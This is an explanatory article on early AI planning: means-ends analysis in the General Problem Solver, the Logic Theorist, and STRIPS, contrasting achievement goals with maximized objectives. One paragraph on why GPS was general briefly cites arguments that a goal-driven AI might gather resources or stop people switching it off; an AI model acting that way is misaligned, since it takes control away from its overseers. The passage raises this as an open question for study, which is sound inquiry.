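# Means-ends analysis and goal-state planning, from the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

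## What does "goal" mean in a planning program?

In artificial intelligence, planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to one that meets a goal. Two early programs set the pattern for the field: the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, and STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. Both treat a goal as a condition and search for actions that would make it true. Their central method, means-ends analysis, is to find a difference between the present situation and the goal, then choose an action that reduces it.

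Economists and decision theorists, by contrast, usually describe what an agent is after as a quantity, where more is better. Ordinary speech uses "goal" for both this quantity and a planner's goal state, so an argument can easily start with one meaning and finish with the other.

### A robot, a box and a door

Suppose a robot is in room 2 of a two-room building, a box is in room 1, and the only door between the rooms is shut. Somebody wants the box in room 2.

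A *state* is the program's complete description of a situation at one moment. Here it consists of three facts: which room the robot is in, which room the box is in, and whether the door is open. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight states. The description is complete only in the sense that it covers every fact the program represents. It omits the weight of the box and any obstacle behind the door, so the program cannot take them into account.

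An *operator* is a described action that turns one state into another. In a 1959 paper in Computers and Automation, Newell, Shaw and Simon give the example of a saw, which turns logs into boards. The robot has four operators: open the door, shut the door, go through the door, and push the box through the door. Each has preconditions, facts that must hold before the operator can work. To push the box through the door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must be open.

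A *plan* is a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. Here the plan has three steps: open the door, go through, and push the box back. One way to find a plan is to build a *search tree*. The starting state is the root, each operator that applies there adds a branch, and each resulting state branches in the same way. At the root, the robot can only open the door. It can then shut the door again or go through. After three steps, the tree has four branches. One ends with the box in room 2. Two end in the same useless state, with the robot in room 2, the door open and the box where it started. The fourth ends with the robot in the same room as the box and the door shut.

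That tree is tiny because the robot can do so little. Newell and Simon (1976) point out in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that if every state gives rise to B new branches, a tree of depth D has B^D branches at its tips. With ten operators available at each step and a plan twelve steps long, that is a trillion branches. Much of the early work on planning therefore went into heuristics for deciding which branches to skip. Heuristics are rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes fail.

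### A condition or a number

The request was for the box to be in room 2. Four of the eight states satisfy it, since the robot may be in either room and the door may be open or shut. This request is an *achievement goal*, a condition that a state either satisfies or does not, and the task is over as soon as a state satisfies it. Newell and Simon base their definition of a problem on this idea. They define stating a problem as supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it as generating a candidate that passes the test. Checkmate is one of their examples, since a chess position either is checkmate or is not.

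An *objective function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers being better. Suppose the robot's owner awards ten points if the box ends up in room 2 and takes off one point for each action. The three-step plan scores 7. A plan in which the robot opens the door, shuts it, opens it again and then fetches the box scores 5. Both plans meet the achievement goal, but the objective function ranks the shorter one higher. It also ranks all failed plans against each other.

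Often an action has several possible outcomes. The usual way to extend an objective function to such cases is *expected utility*, the average of the numbers given to an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over its possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the number, or utility, assigned to that outcome. For example, suppose the robot can push the box fast or slowly. A fast push delivers the box early with probability 0.8 and breaks it with probability 0.2. A slow push always delivers it intact but late. If early delivery is worth 10, late delivery 9 and a broken box 0, the fast push has an expected utility of 8 and the slow push 9, so a maximizing robot pushes slowly. If the chance of breakage were only 0.05, the fast push would have the higher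 expected utility, 9.5.

Weighting by probability is an older idea, but the standard modern source is the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They showed that if someone's choices between gambles obey certain rules of consistency, the person chooses as if maximizing the expected value of a utility function. That function can be derived from the choices themselves, without introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the resulting doctrine, that one ought to maximize expected utility, the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four standing challenges to it, including risk aversion and goods that are hard to compare.

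A program can use numbers to guide its search without having an objective function in this sense. Chess programs score positions, and Newell and Simon describe those scores as approximate and often wrong measures of whether a line of play is heading for a win. They also describe a more general technique, best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal. The scores guide the search, but the program is still looking for a state that passes the test, and it no longer needs the scores once it finds one.

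### Working back from an end

Reasoning from an end to an action one can take now is much older than computers. Aristotle discusses it in Book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. People take the end as settled and ask what means would achieve it, then how to get those means, until they reach something within their power. He compares this to analyzing a construction in geometry, where the last step found is the first to be carried out.

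The box problem follows this pattern. To get the box into room 2, the robot must push it there. To push it, the robot must be in room 1 with the door open. To get to room 1, it must go through the door, which also requires the door to be open, and it can open the door from where it stands. The plan therefore starts with opening the door, the last step the reasoning reached. Aristotle also covers the case where no plan exists. He says people give up the search when they reach something impossible, such as needing money they cannot get.

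Most of this reads like an account of achievement goals. There is one complication. Where several means would serve, Aristotle has people ask which attains the end "most easily and best", so a comparison of better and worse enters at the choice of means even though the end itself stays fixed. (Scholars also dispute whether he really meant that nobody deliberates about ends. Much depends on how one translates the Greek phrase for "means".)

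Aristotle's ideas resemble those in the first planning programs, but the evidence does not show that he influenced them. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) names as precursors the psychologist Otto Selz and Adriaan de Groot, who had studied how chess players think, and does not cite Aristotle. George Pólya, the mathematician who wrote *How to Solve It*, is a more plausible candidate, since Newell took every course he taught at Stanford. Yet *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) notes that the early papers do not cite Pólya either. Newell later suspected an influence that had gone unnoticed at the time.

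### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon met at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Newell had studied physics and then, for a year, mathematics. At RAND he worked in a laboratory where researchers watched crews make decisions in a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station. Shaw was an actuary turned systems programmer. Simon, a political scientist who had studied how organisations make decisions, joined as a consultant in 1952. Newell and Shaw wrote a program that printed simulated radar maps for the crews, and the work convinced all three men that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers.

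Newell also knew the maximizing tradition firsthand. Laird and Rosenbloom report that he had worked on game theory with Morgenstern at Princeton. He turned to AI after a talk on pattern recognition in November 1954 and set out to program chess, drawing on psychology and rules of thumb instead of optimization.

Chess proved too large for the machines of the day. The group tried geometry and then settled on symbolic logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. The group developed the Logic Theorist, a program for discovering proofs. Simon worked through it by hand in December 1955. In further trials, his wife, his children and some graduate students played the parts of the program. On 9 August 1956, the program produced its first proof on a computer.

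The Logic Theorist starts from the expression it has to prove and works backward. It first tries to turn a known theorem into that expression by substituting new terms for the theorem's variables. If that fails, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the desired expression, and takes on the proof of A as a new problem. If that also fails, it tries chaining. To prove "a implies c" when it already has "a implies b", it needs only to prove "b implies c". In the last two methods, the new problem is a *subgoal*, a condition that the program pursues because reaching it helps to reach another goal.

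Newell and colleagues trace the program through a very small example, the proof of "p implies p". The program first tries substitution, which does not produce a proof. It then finds a theorem that would yield the result if it could prove "p", but it cannot, because "p" is not true in general. Finally it finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It now has to prove only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

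In the main experiment, the program received the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in order and proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, while a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program's performance depended heavily on what was already in memory. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds and one step when it had the earlier theorems, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters gave back one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded after fifteen minutes, in three steps.

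These results came from selective search rather than speed. Newell and colleagues estimated that the best exhaustive method they could devise would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell wrote in 1970 that a brute-force search would have had to examine so many possibilities that the number would be hundreds or thousands of digits long, whereas the Logic Theorist typically searched about 50 branches for its harder proofs. Working backward eliminated many of the possibilities. For example, to turn the axiom "p implies (q or p)" into "r implies (r or r)", comparing the first letter of each is enough to show that r must replace p, so no other substitution for p has to be tried.

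The program's goal was to find a proof, and any valid proof would do. For theorem 2.85 it happened to find one shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, which delighted Russell, but the task had not called for brevity. The version that Newell and Simon published in 1956 could report whether it had found a proof but could not print one. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reports what is probably the first machine run of that version, which only people had executed before. After repairs, including a fix for a substitution routine that ran forever, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The margin over the famous 38 is hard to interpret, because that figure comes from a later version whose time and memory limits nobody seems to have recorded. But the run does show that the 1956 design worked, for which the only earlier evidence was hand simulation and its makers' word.

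### Why one program for many tasks?

In their 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that a program can serve as a theory of how people solve problems. Their example was the Logic Theorist. Like a human student, it did better when problems came in a helpful order, and a hint could get it past an obstacle. They conceded that they had not fitted the program to data on human behaviour, and by 1970 Simon and Newell were calling the evidence that it solved problems by human methods "slender". But the program had shown that the ability to read, write, store, erase and compare patterns is enough to do something that requires thought in people.

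A theory of human thinking has to cover more than logic, though. Newell and colleagues expected the program behind a person's mathematics to resemble the program behind the same person's chess, and argued that there could be no theory of problem solving if every person and every task were wholly idiosyncratic. The Logic Theorist was little help because its heuristics were specific to symbolic logic, and even there it matched human behavior poorly. When the group recorded college students thinking aloud as they worked on logic problems, the students kept choosing steps by how much closer each would bring them to their goal. The General Problem Solver was an attempt to put that habit into a program and to keep the problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular task.

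The goals in that program were still conditions to make true. Many people who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous also start from a system with a goal and ask what it would do to reach it, such as whether it would gather resources or prevent people from switching it off. In the box example, a robot with the achievement goal has nothing left to do once the box is in room 2, while a robot that scores a point for every box it delivers can always raise its score by delivering another. Do the people making these arguments assume a condition to achieve or a quantity to maximize, and would their conclusions still follow if they assumed the other?

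## How does the General Problem Solver work toward a goal?

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, deals only with objects and operators. An object is what planners now call a state, such as a logical expression, a chess position or an arrangement of people on two river banks. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958, and *Computers and Automation* printed it in July 1959, after its presentation at a conference in Paris. Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), a manual for people who had to work on the code, is the most detailed account.

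### Three types of goal

The 1959 paper introduces means-ends analysis through the example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows the car needs one, so the parent needs a telephone to tell them. At each step the parent identifies a difficulty and looks for something that removes difficulties of that kind.

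GPS does the same with three types of goal:

- transform object A into object B
- reduce difference D between A and B
- apply operator Q to object A

Each type has its own method, and each method leaves part of the work to another. To transform A into B, the program lines the two objects up and compares them part by part. If it finds a difference, it sets up a subgoal to reduce it. To reduce a difference, it looks for an operator that affects differences of that kind and sets up a subgoal to apply it. To apply an operator, it compares the object with the form the operator requires. A mismatch there is one more difference, so the program sets up another subgoal to reduce it. In outline:

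```
TRANSFORM(A, B)
    compare A with B
    if there is no difference, stop: success
    D  = the hardest difference
    A' = REDUCE(D, A, B)
    TRANSFORM(A', B)

REDUCE(D, A, B)
    for each operator Q that the table of connections lists for D
        if Q passes the feasibility test
            A' = APPLY(Q, A)
            if that worked, return A'
    fail

APPLY(Q, A)
    compare A with what Q requires
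    if A fits, return the object that Q produces
    D  = the hardest difference
    A' = REDUCE(D, A, what Q requires)
    return APPLY(Q, A')
```

When a goal fails, the program can also go back to an earlier goal and try another way of reaching it.

The robot from the previous section shows how the calls nest. TRANSFORM finds the box in the wrong room, and REDUCE picks the operator that pushes it through the door. APPLY then finds that the robot is in the wrong room too, and that the door is shut. If the robot's position counts as the harder of these two differences, REDUCE picks "go through the door" first. APPLY finds the door shut, and another call to REDUCE picks "open the door", which the robot can do at once. The calls then finish in reverse order, so the robot opens the door, goes through it, and pushes the box.

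Newell describes a goal in the program as "a collection of information that defines a desired state of affairs", together with the means of reaching it and the history of earlier attempts. Only the desired state of affairs is an achievement goal, but the program depends on the other information too. The program can return to a goal any number of times, and the history ensures that each attempt differs from the last. If an earlier attempt succeeded, a new one looks for a different solution. Each goal filled 100 to 150 words of memory on a machine with about 32,000, only half of which was free for work on the problem. When space ran short, the program moved goals to auxiliary storage.

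### Choosing a difference and an operator

The *table of connections* is a grid with the differences down one side and the operators along the top. A mark in a cell means that the operator affects that difference. In the logic task, two expressions can differ in which letters they contain, how often each letter occurs, their "not" signs, their connectives (such as "and" or "implies"), the grouping of their parts, or the order of those parts. Rule 1 swaps the two parts of an "and" or "or" expression, so it has a mark in the row for order. Newell, Shaw and Simon supplied the table themselves, but they remarked that a program could easily work it out by comparing the two sides of each rule. For example, the two sides of rule 1 differ only in order.

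A rule marked in the table may still not fit the expression at hand. The *feasibility test* quickly rejects rules that clearly won't fit, before the program sets up a goal to apply them. Among other things, it checks whether the rule and the expression have the same main connective. Rule 1 has an "or" version and an "and" version, and if the expression is an "and", the test rejects the "or" version.

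The *ordering of differences* ranks differences from hard to easy. In the 1959 paper, a missing letter comes first, followed by a surplus letter, the wrong number of occurrences, sign, connective, grouping and order. Any difference between whole expressions outranks any difference between their parts. GPS works on the hardest difference first, even if this creates easier ones, and it rejects a subgoal that is harder than one of its supergoals, the goals it serves. It also does not take on a harder difference after an easier one. The remaining difficulties are meant to shrink as the search goes on. Whether they do depends on the task and the ranking, and the method is sure to succeed under certain known conditions.

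A small problem shows all three devices at work. GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It compares the two expressions, finds R on the wrong side, and uses rule 1 to swap the sides. The bracket still has "implies" where the target has "or". In the 1959 trace, GPS first tries rule 5, which rewrites an "or" as a denied "and". But rule 5 needs an "or" to start from, so GPS would first have to change "implies" to "or", which is the difference it was trying to remove. GPS rejects that subgoal as no easier than the goal above it. It then applies rule 6, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B", to get "P or Q", and uses rule 1 again to put the letters in the right order.

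The 1959 trace uses 16 goals, and the version that Newell documented in 1963 solves the same problem in 10. Three of the six extra goals come from the detour through rule 5, which the later feasibility test avoids. The other three are separate goals for fitting an expression to a rule, which the later version does as part of applying the rule. Both versions stop as soon as a comparison shows no difference, without checking whether another derivation would be shorter.

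### A run that fails

Newell and Simon published a harder case in 1961, in a paper called *GPS: A Program that Simulates Human Thought*. The starting expression is "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", and the target is "not (not-Q and P)". The program has the same twelve rules. Its run goes as follows:

| Goals | What the program tries | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Transform the start into the target; remove R, which the target lacks | Looks for a rule that removes letters |
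| 3–5 | Rule 8, keeping the left half | "R implies not-P"; now Q is missing; rejects the goal of adding it |
| 6–8 | Rule 8, keeping the right half | "not-R implies Q"; now P is missing; rejects the goal of adding it |
| 9–11 | Rule 7, which needs an "or" in the left half; rule 6 to get one | "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" |
| 12–14 | Rule 7 again, which needs an "or" in the right half; rule 6 to get one | "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)" |
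| 15–17 | Rule 7 again, which needs both Rs to have the same sign; rule 6 on the right half | "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" |
| 18–19 | Rule 7 again, which needs an "or" in the right half | Rejects the goal of changing the connective |

Rule 8 lets GPS drop either half of an "and", which could remove an R. But each half contains a letter that the target needs, and GPS would have to add that letter back. GPS ranks adding a letter as the hardest difference, harder than the removal it started with, so it abandons both attempts.

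Rule 7 turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)", which has one A fewer. The starting expression has the right general shape, with an R in each half, but it has "implies" in both places where the rule requires "or". GPS makes each mismatch a subgoal and fixes it with rule 6. It then compares the letters and finds "not-R" on one side and "R" on the other. Rule 6 can change that sign, but only by turning the "or" back into an "implies", so goal 17 produces the same expression as goal 11. Repairing the connective again would mean taking on a harder difference after an easier one, so GPS rejects goal 19. It finds no other rules for the goals still open, and the episode ends in failure. A mark in the table of connections shows only that a rule changes the right kind of thing, and even success with rule 7 would have helped little, because it would have left an R in the expression.

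Rule 8 was the right first step. A solution extracts and keeps both halves, then joins them with a rule that takes two expressions at once. GPS did not find this solution because it tested whether each half alone could become the target.

The 1959 paper shows another part of GPS solving the same problem after the ordinary method has failed. Newell, Shaw and Simon call this part planning, in a narrower sense than the field later adopted. The program removes the connectives, the signs and the order of letters from the problem, so that the start becomes (PR)(QR) and the target (PQ). It solves this simpler problem with the same goals and methods, then uses the steps as a plan for the original. The first plan fails when the program tries it. The second uses rule 8 twice and then rule 12, which goes from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C". To apply rule 12, GPS rewrites "not-R implies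 Q" as "not-Q implies R". Together with "R implies not-P", this gives "not-Q implies not-P", which rules 6 and 5 turn into the target. The whole solution takes 25 goals. Newell, Shaw and Simon present planning as a remedy for the one-step lookahead of means-ends analysis, but they acknowledge that it may produce no plan, or a plan that cannot work.

### The student at the blackboard

In their 1961 paper, Newell and Simon compared the program's trace of the failed run with a *protocol*, a transcript of what a person said while thinking aloud about the same problem. The person was an engineering student, who worked at a blackboard showing the starting expression and the target. He knew the twelve rules as ways of rearranging letters and signs, but did not know that they came from logic. He had practiced using them and had done one earlier problem of this sort. When he asked for a rule, the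 experimenter applied it and wrote the result on the board.

The student and GPS match closely for much of the way. The student first thought of using rule 8 to get rid of one side, but dropped the idea because he would lose either the Q or the P. Then he wanted to remove the "implies" signs, thought of rule 6, and planned to go on to rule 7. After that, he noticed that one R needed a "not". The sign had been wrong from the start, but neither he nor the program had addressed it until the connectives were dealt with. Both also tried to fix the R on the right, though changing the one on the left would have worked as well. He finished at the same expression as GPS, looked through the rules again, and said he was "just sort of lost for a second".

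This is better evidence than a matching final answer, because the program and the student consider the same steps and reject them for the same reasons. A program that tried rules at random might also get stuck, but not because of a sign that it detected only after fixing two connectives.

Newell and Simon counted five exceptions. GPS did not distinguish between working something out in the head and writing it on the board. It also had no adequate model of how the student searched through the sheet of rules. He sometimes dealt with two cases together, as when he rejected both versions of rule 8 in one sentence, while GPS took them one at a time. Two of his remarks about the task also had no counterpart in the program. The more serious of these came when he needed to change the sign of the R. GPS applied rule 6 a second time to undo its earlier step, but the student said that he should have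 used the rule on only the left side in the first place, and went back to correct it. GPS had no way to look over its own past steps and revise them like this.

They also warned that they were fitting a large program to a small amount of data. By their own account they had built GPS to describe the behavior of students like this one, so its agreement with a short stretch of one protocol is partly a result of the design. Newell's manual shows how much the program could be adjusted. The logic task had several alternative routines for comparing expressions, which he says reflect attempts to fit the program to different people's protocols. Since the comparison decides which difference comes up first, changing the routine can alter the whole course of a run. A stronger test would have been to fit the program to some students' protocols and then use it, unchanged, to predict what other students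 would do.

The manual describes a similar adjustment for the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. People who solved it by moving counters often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one just before it. Newell therefore wrote a special controlling routine that restricted GPS to working from the current position. If a move broke the rule about cannibals, the routine made a second move to undo it. This gave the program something like an external environment, which the logic version had lacked, but Newell had never tried the routine on any other task.

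### How general was it?

In 1959, the claim that GPS was general rested on two subjects, logic and trigonometry. The paper from that year gives a 33-goal proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. Four years later, Newell wrote that people had simulated the trigonometry task by hand and that the program had not yet run it. The tasks that GPS-2-2 could run were logic problems and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

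Adding a task was hard work. Newell lists some eighteen items for anyone adding one, including the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences, and routines for comparing objects, testing whether they are identical, and printing them. He adds that the job still calls for "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Each task also took up memory. The logic task needed 2,100 words and the missionaries task 900, on top of about 4,700 for the general part of the program.

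George Ernst, working with Newell at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, set out to widen the range of tasks while changing the basic method as little as possible. That made the description of tasks the main difficulty, as the title of their paper suggests: Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, asked how a program can accept many kinds of problem and still find the differences its method needs. Their book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven tasks:

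| Task | When it is done | Operators supplied by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | All six people are on the far bank | Boat trips with one or two people |
| Integration | No integral sign remains | Standard integrals and rules of algebra |
| Tower of Hanoi | All the discs are on another peg | Moves of one disc, never onto a smaller one |
| Predicate calculus | Denying the theorem leads to a contradiction | A rule for combining logical clauses |
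| Father and sons | A father and two sons are across a river | Trips in a boat with a weight limit |
| Monkey and bananas | The monkey has the bananas | Walk, move the box, climb, grab |
| Three coins | All show the same face after exactly three moves | Turning over two coins at once |
| Parsing | The words form one grammatical sentence | Rules of grammar |
| Bridges of Königsberg | The walker has crossed all seven bridges once | Crossing a bridge |
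| Water jugs | Two gallons are in the five-gallon jug | Fill, empty, pour |
| Letter series | A pattern accounts for the letters and continues them | Relations such as "same" and "next" |

GPS solved all of these except the Königsberg bridges problem, which Leonhard Euler had proved impossible in the eighteenth century. Every entry in the middle column is an achievement goal, and none requires finding the best of several acceptable results. In several cases, nobody could have written out the finished state beforehand. For example, a person who asks for an integral does not yet have the answer, so the goal has to describe a feature of the answer, which is that it contains no integral sign.

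Means-ends analysis starts well on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. All six people are on the left bank and should be on the right. Suppose GPS first tries to reduce the number of cannibals on the left and sends two of them across. One cannibal still has to cross, but the operator can be applied only when the boat is on the left, and it is now on the right. Moving the boat becomes a subgoal. GPS accepts it because the boat's position is ranked as an easier difference than the people's positions, and one cannibal rows back. Two cannibals can then cross, which leaves three missionaries on the left and three cannibals on the right. These are the first three of the eleven crossings in a standard solution. On the sixth, a missionary and a cannibal have to row back together, which raises the number of people on the wrong bank from two to four.

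For the monkey task, the whole of what a person supplied fits on a page. Rapaport (2001), in *G.P.S. (continued)*, reproduces it from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. The monkey is at place 1, a box is at place 2, and the bananas hang out of reach over a third place. A state consists of the monkey's place, the box's place and the contents of the monkey's hand. There are four operators:

- *Walk* takes the monkey to any of the three places.
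- *Move box* takes the monkey and the box to any of the three places, provided the monkey is on the floor beside the box.
- *Climb* puts the monkey on the box, provided it is at the same place.
- *Get bananas* puts the bananas in its hand, provided the box is under them and the monkey is on the box.

The goal is only for the monkey's hand to hold the bananas, but getting them requires changing the positions of both the box and the monkey. The person who wrote the specification ranked the box's position as the harder difference, so GPS deals with the box first. The monkey has to be next to the box to move it. In the sequence that Rapaport reproduces, the monkey therefore walks to the box, moves it under the bananas, climbs up and takes them.

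The ranking prevents GPS from having the monkey climb the box too early. If the monkey's place came first in the ranking, GPS would have the monkey climb the box at place 2, where it could not move the box and would have to walk off it before going any further. The table of connections does not help here, because the specification lists every operator as relevant to every difference. A person supplied the facts of the situation and decided that the box could be moved and climbed, that only three places mattered, and which difference to settle first, and GPS then found the order of the four actions.

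## How does STRIPS represent and reach a goal?

GPS worked on expressions and puzzles, where a move does exactly what its rule describes. In the late 1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) needed a planner for a robot that moved around real rooms. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the robot as a wheeled cart the size of a small refrigerator. It carried a television camera, a device for measuring distances, and feelers that registered contact. It could recognize doorways and push large boxes. The group named the robot Shakey because its camera shook so much when it moved.

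STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) made Shakey's plans. It combines two approaches. Richard Fikes, who came to SRI in 1969 from Newell and Simon's university, was trained in the GPS style of problem solving, while Nils Nilsson and his colleagues at SRI worked with logic and theorem-proving programs. The group developed STRIPS largely in response to the difficulties of its earlier planner, which used logic alone.

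### A plan read off a proof

Cordell Green built that earlier planner. His idea was to prove that a state satisfying the goal exists and then extract the plan from the proof (Green, 1969, *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*). Each fact carries a label for the state in which it holds, so AT(object1, b, s1) means that object 1 is at place b in state s1. Each action is a function from states to states, so push(object1, b, c, s) is the state that results from pushing object 1 from b to c in state s.

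Suppose the program has three axioms. Object 1 is at b in state s1. In any state where it is at b, pushing it from b to c produces a state where it is at c. The third axiom does the same for a push from c to d. To get the object to d, a person asks the program to prove that there is some state in which object 1 is at d. The program uses *resolution*, a method that denies the statement in question and combines the denial with the axioms until a contradiction appears. Along the way it records what the unknown state has to be. The record ends up as:

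```
push(object1, c, d, push(object1, b, c, s1))
```

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. The same program solved the monkey and bananas problem, with an answer that nests "reach" around "climb" around "move the box". Green accepted any sequence of actions that led to a state in the target class, so these were achievement goals too.

### The frame problem

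Suppose Shakey rolls across the room. The axiom for rolling gives the robot's position in the new state, but not the boxes' positions. A person would assume the boxes haven't moved, but a theorem prover can use only what it can derive, so it needs another axiom stating that the boxes stay put when the robot rolls. Green also needed an axiom for pushing, stating that every object except the one pushed keeps its position. Having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged is called the *frame problem*, a name Green credits to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.

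The small robot example from the first section shows how the number of these statements grows. The robot's world has three facts and four operators, which makes twelve pairs of a fact and an operator. In five of these pairs, the operator changes the fact. Opening and shutting change the door, going through changes the robot's room, and pushing changes the room of both robot and box. The other seven pairs each need a statement such as "opening the door leaves the box where it is". Adding a lamp that no operator affects would require four more statements. A world with a hundred facts and ten operators that each change two facts would need 980.

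A general axiom like Green's can cover many objects at once, but the program still has to apply it during the search. In *STRIPS*, a technical note they wrote before finishing the program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) point out that the prover may have to show after every move that a given box is still where it was. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, lists this first among the major disadvantages of Green's approach. The program had to re-establish every unchanged property of the world after each step, even those irrelevant to the task.

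Nilsson and Fikes also objected that Green's planner had to search for both a series of actions and proofs of what holds in a given situation, all within a single proof. A general theorem prover cannot distinguish these searches, and Nilsson and Fikes called the result "gross inefficiency".

### Add lists and delete lists

STRIPS uses theorem proving only for questions about one moment. Does the goal hold here? Can this operator apply here? A separate procedure, outside the logic, works out what the world will be like after an action. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, define a problem by three things:

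- an initial *world model*, the set of statements that the program holds about its surroundings at the start
- a set of operators, each with its precondition and its effects
- a goal formula, the statement to make true

STRIPS expresses its world models and goals in first-order predicate calculus, a logical notation for stating relations between things and claims that begin "for every x" or "there is an x". For example, the formula AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and", is the goal of having boxes B and C at place a. This is an achievement goal, which STRIPS reaches when it produces a world model from which the goal formula can be proved.

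The effects of an operator consist of two lists. The *delete list* contains the statements that may no longer be true after the action, and the *add list* contains the statements that the action makes true. Here is the operator for pushing object k from place m to place n, where ATR gives the robot's position:

```
push(k, m, n)
    precondition:  ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
    delete list:   ATR(m), AT(k, m)
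    add list:      ATR(n), AT(k, n)
```

To get the next world model, STRIPS removes the statements on the delete list and then adds those on the add list. If M is the old model and M′ the new one:

M′ = (M − delete list) ∪ add list

Anything an operator does not mention stays the same. The push operator does not mention the other boxes, so they stay where they were, and nobody has to write an axiom about them. In 1993 Fikes and Nilsson called this the "STRIPS assumption" and said the operator representation built on it was arguably the program's main technical contribution.

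The order of deleting and adding matters only when a statement is on both lists. If the robot "pushes" a box from b to b, the statement that the box is at b is on both. Deleting first leaves the box at b. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) writes the rule with the addition first, which would leave the box with no location.

Writing a complete delete list can be hard. Suppose boxes 1 and 2 stand side by side, and the program has derived the statement "box 1 is next to box 2" from their positions. If the robot pushes box 1 away, that statement becomes false, but it isn't on the push operator's delete list. To handle this, Fikes and Nilsson chose a set of primitive relations, such as position, and stored with each derived statement the primitive statements it depends on. If one of those is deleted, the program stops using the derived statement. A delete list can also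 contain a pattern, so the operator for moving the robot can delete any statement about which way the robot is facing.

### An unfinished proof as a difference

In GPS, a person had to define the possible differences and supply a table connecting them with operators. STRIPS keeps the means-ends strategy, which Fikes and Nilsson credit to GPS, but gets its differences from the theorem prover. To test whether a goal holds, the prover adds the goal's negation to the world model and searches for a contradiction. If it finds none after a set amount of effort, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof, made up of the negated goal and the statements derived from it, as the difference between the world model and the goal.

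If the goal is ATR(b) and the robot is at a, the denial of the goal, "the robot is not at b", contradicts nothing in the world model. The statement "the robot is at b" would contradict it, and that statement is on the add list of goto(m, b), the operator that moves the robot from some place m to b. To find this operator, STRIPS first lists candidates by comparing the relations in the unfinished proof with those on the operators' add lists. The prover then checks whether the statements a candidate adds would let the proof continue. This check also fills in some of the operator's parameters, in this case setting the destination to b and leaving the starting place m open.

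The precondition of goto(m, b) is that the robot is at m, and this becomes a subgoal. The prover shows that it holds if m = a, so STRIPS applies goto(a, b). The goal follows from the new world model.

This way of choosing operators ignores the delete lists. As Fikes and Nilsson noted in 1993, an operator may add a statement that the proof needs but delete another that the proof already relied on, so the proof still fails. Because of the limit on effort, STRIPS may also treat a goal as unmet if it follows from the world model only by a very long proof, and start planning to bring about something that is already true.

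### Gathering three boxes

Fikes and Nilsson illustrate the whole process with a robot that has to bring three boxes together. The robot is at a, and boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at b, c and d. The main goal, G0, is for all three boxes to be at some place x. The only operators are goto and push.

STRIPS pairs each world model with a *goal list*. The main goal stays at the end, each new subgoal goes to the front, and the program always works on the one at the front. Fikes and Nilsson trace the run as far as the model M2, and the rest follows the same pattern:

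| World model | Goal list | What STRIPS does |
|---|---|---|
| M0: robot at a; boxes at b, c, d | G0 | Finds no proof. If x is b, boxes 2 and 3 are in the wrong place. Chooses push(BOX2, m, b), whose precondition becomes G1 |
| M0 | G1, G0 | G1 requires box 2 and the robot at the same place m. Box 2 is at c and the robot is not. Chooses goto(m, c), whose precondition becomes G2 |
| M0 | G2, G1, G0 | G2 requires the robot at some place m, which holds if m is a. Applies goto(a, c) |
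| M1: robot at c; boxes at b, c, d | G1, G0 | G1 holds if m is c. Applies push(BOX2, c, b) |
| M2: robot at b; boxes at b, b, d | G0 | Finds no proof, because box 3 is in the wrong place. Chooses push(BOX3, m, b), whose precondition becomes G3 |
| M2 | G3, G0 | Box 3 is at d and the robot is not. Chooses goto(m, d), whose precondition becomes G4 |
| M2 | G4, G3, G0 | G4 holds if m is b. Applies goto(b, d) |
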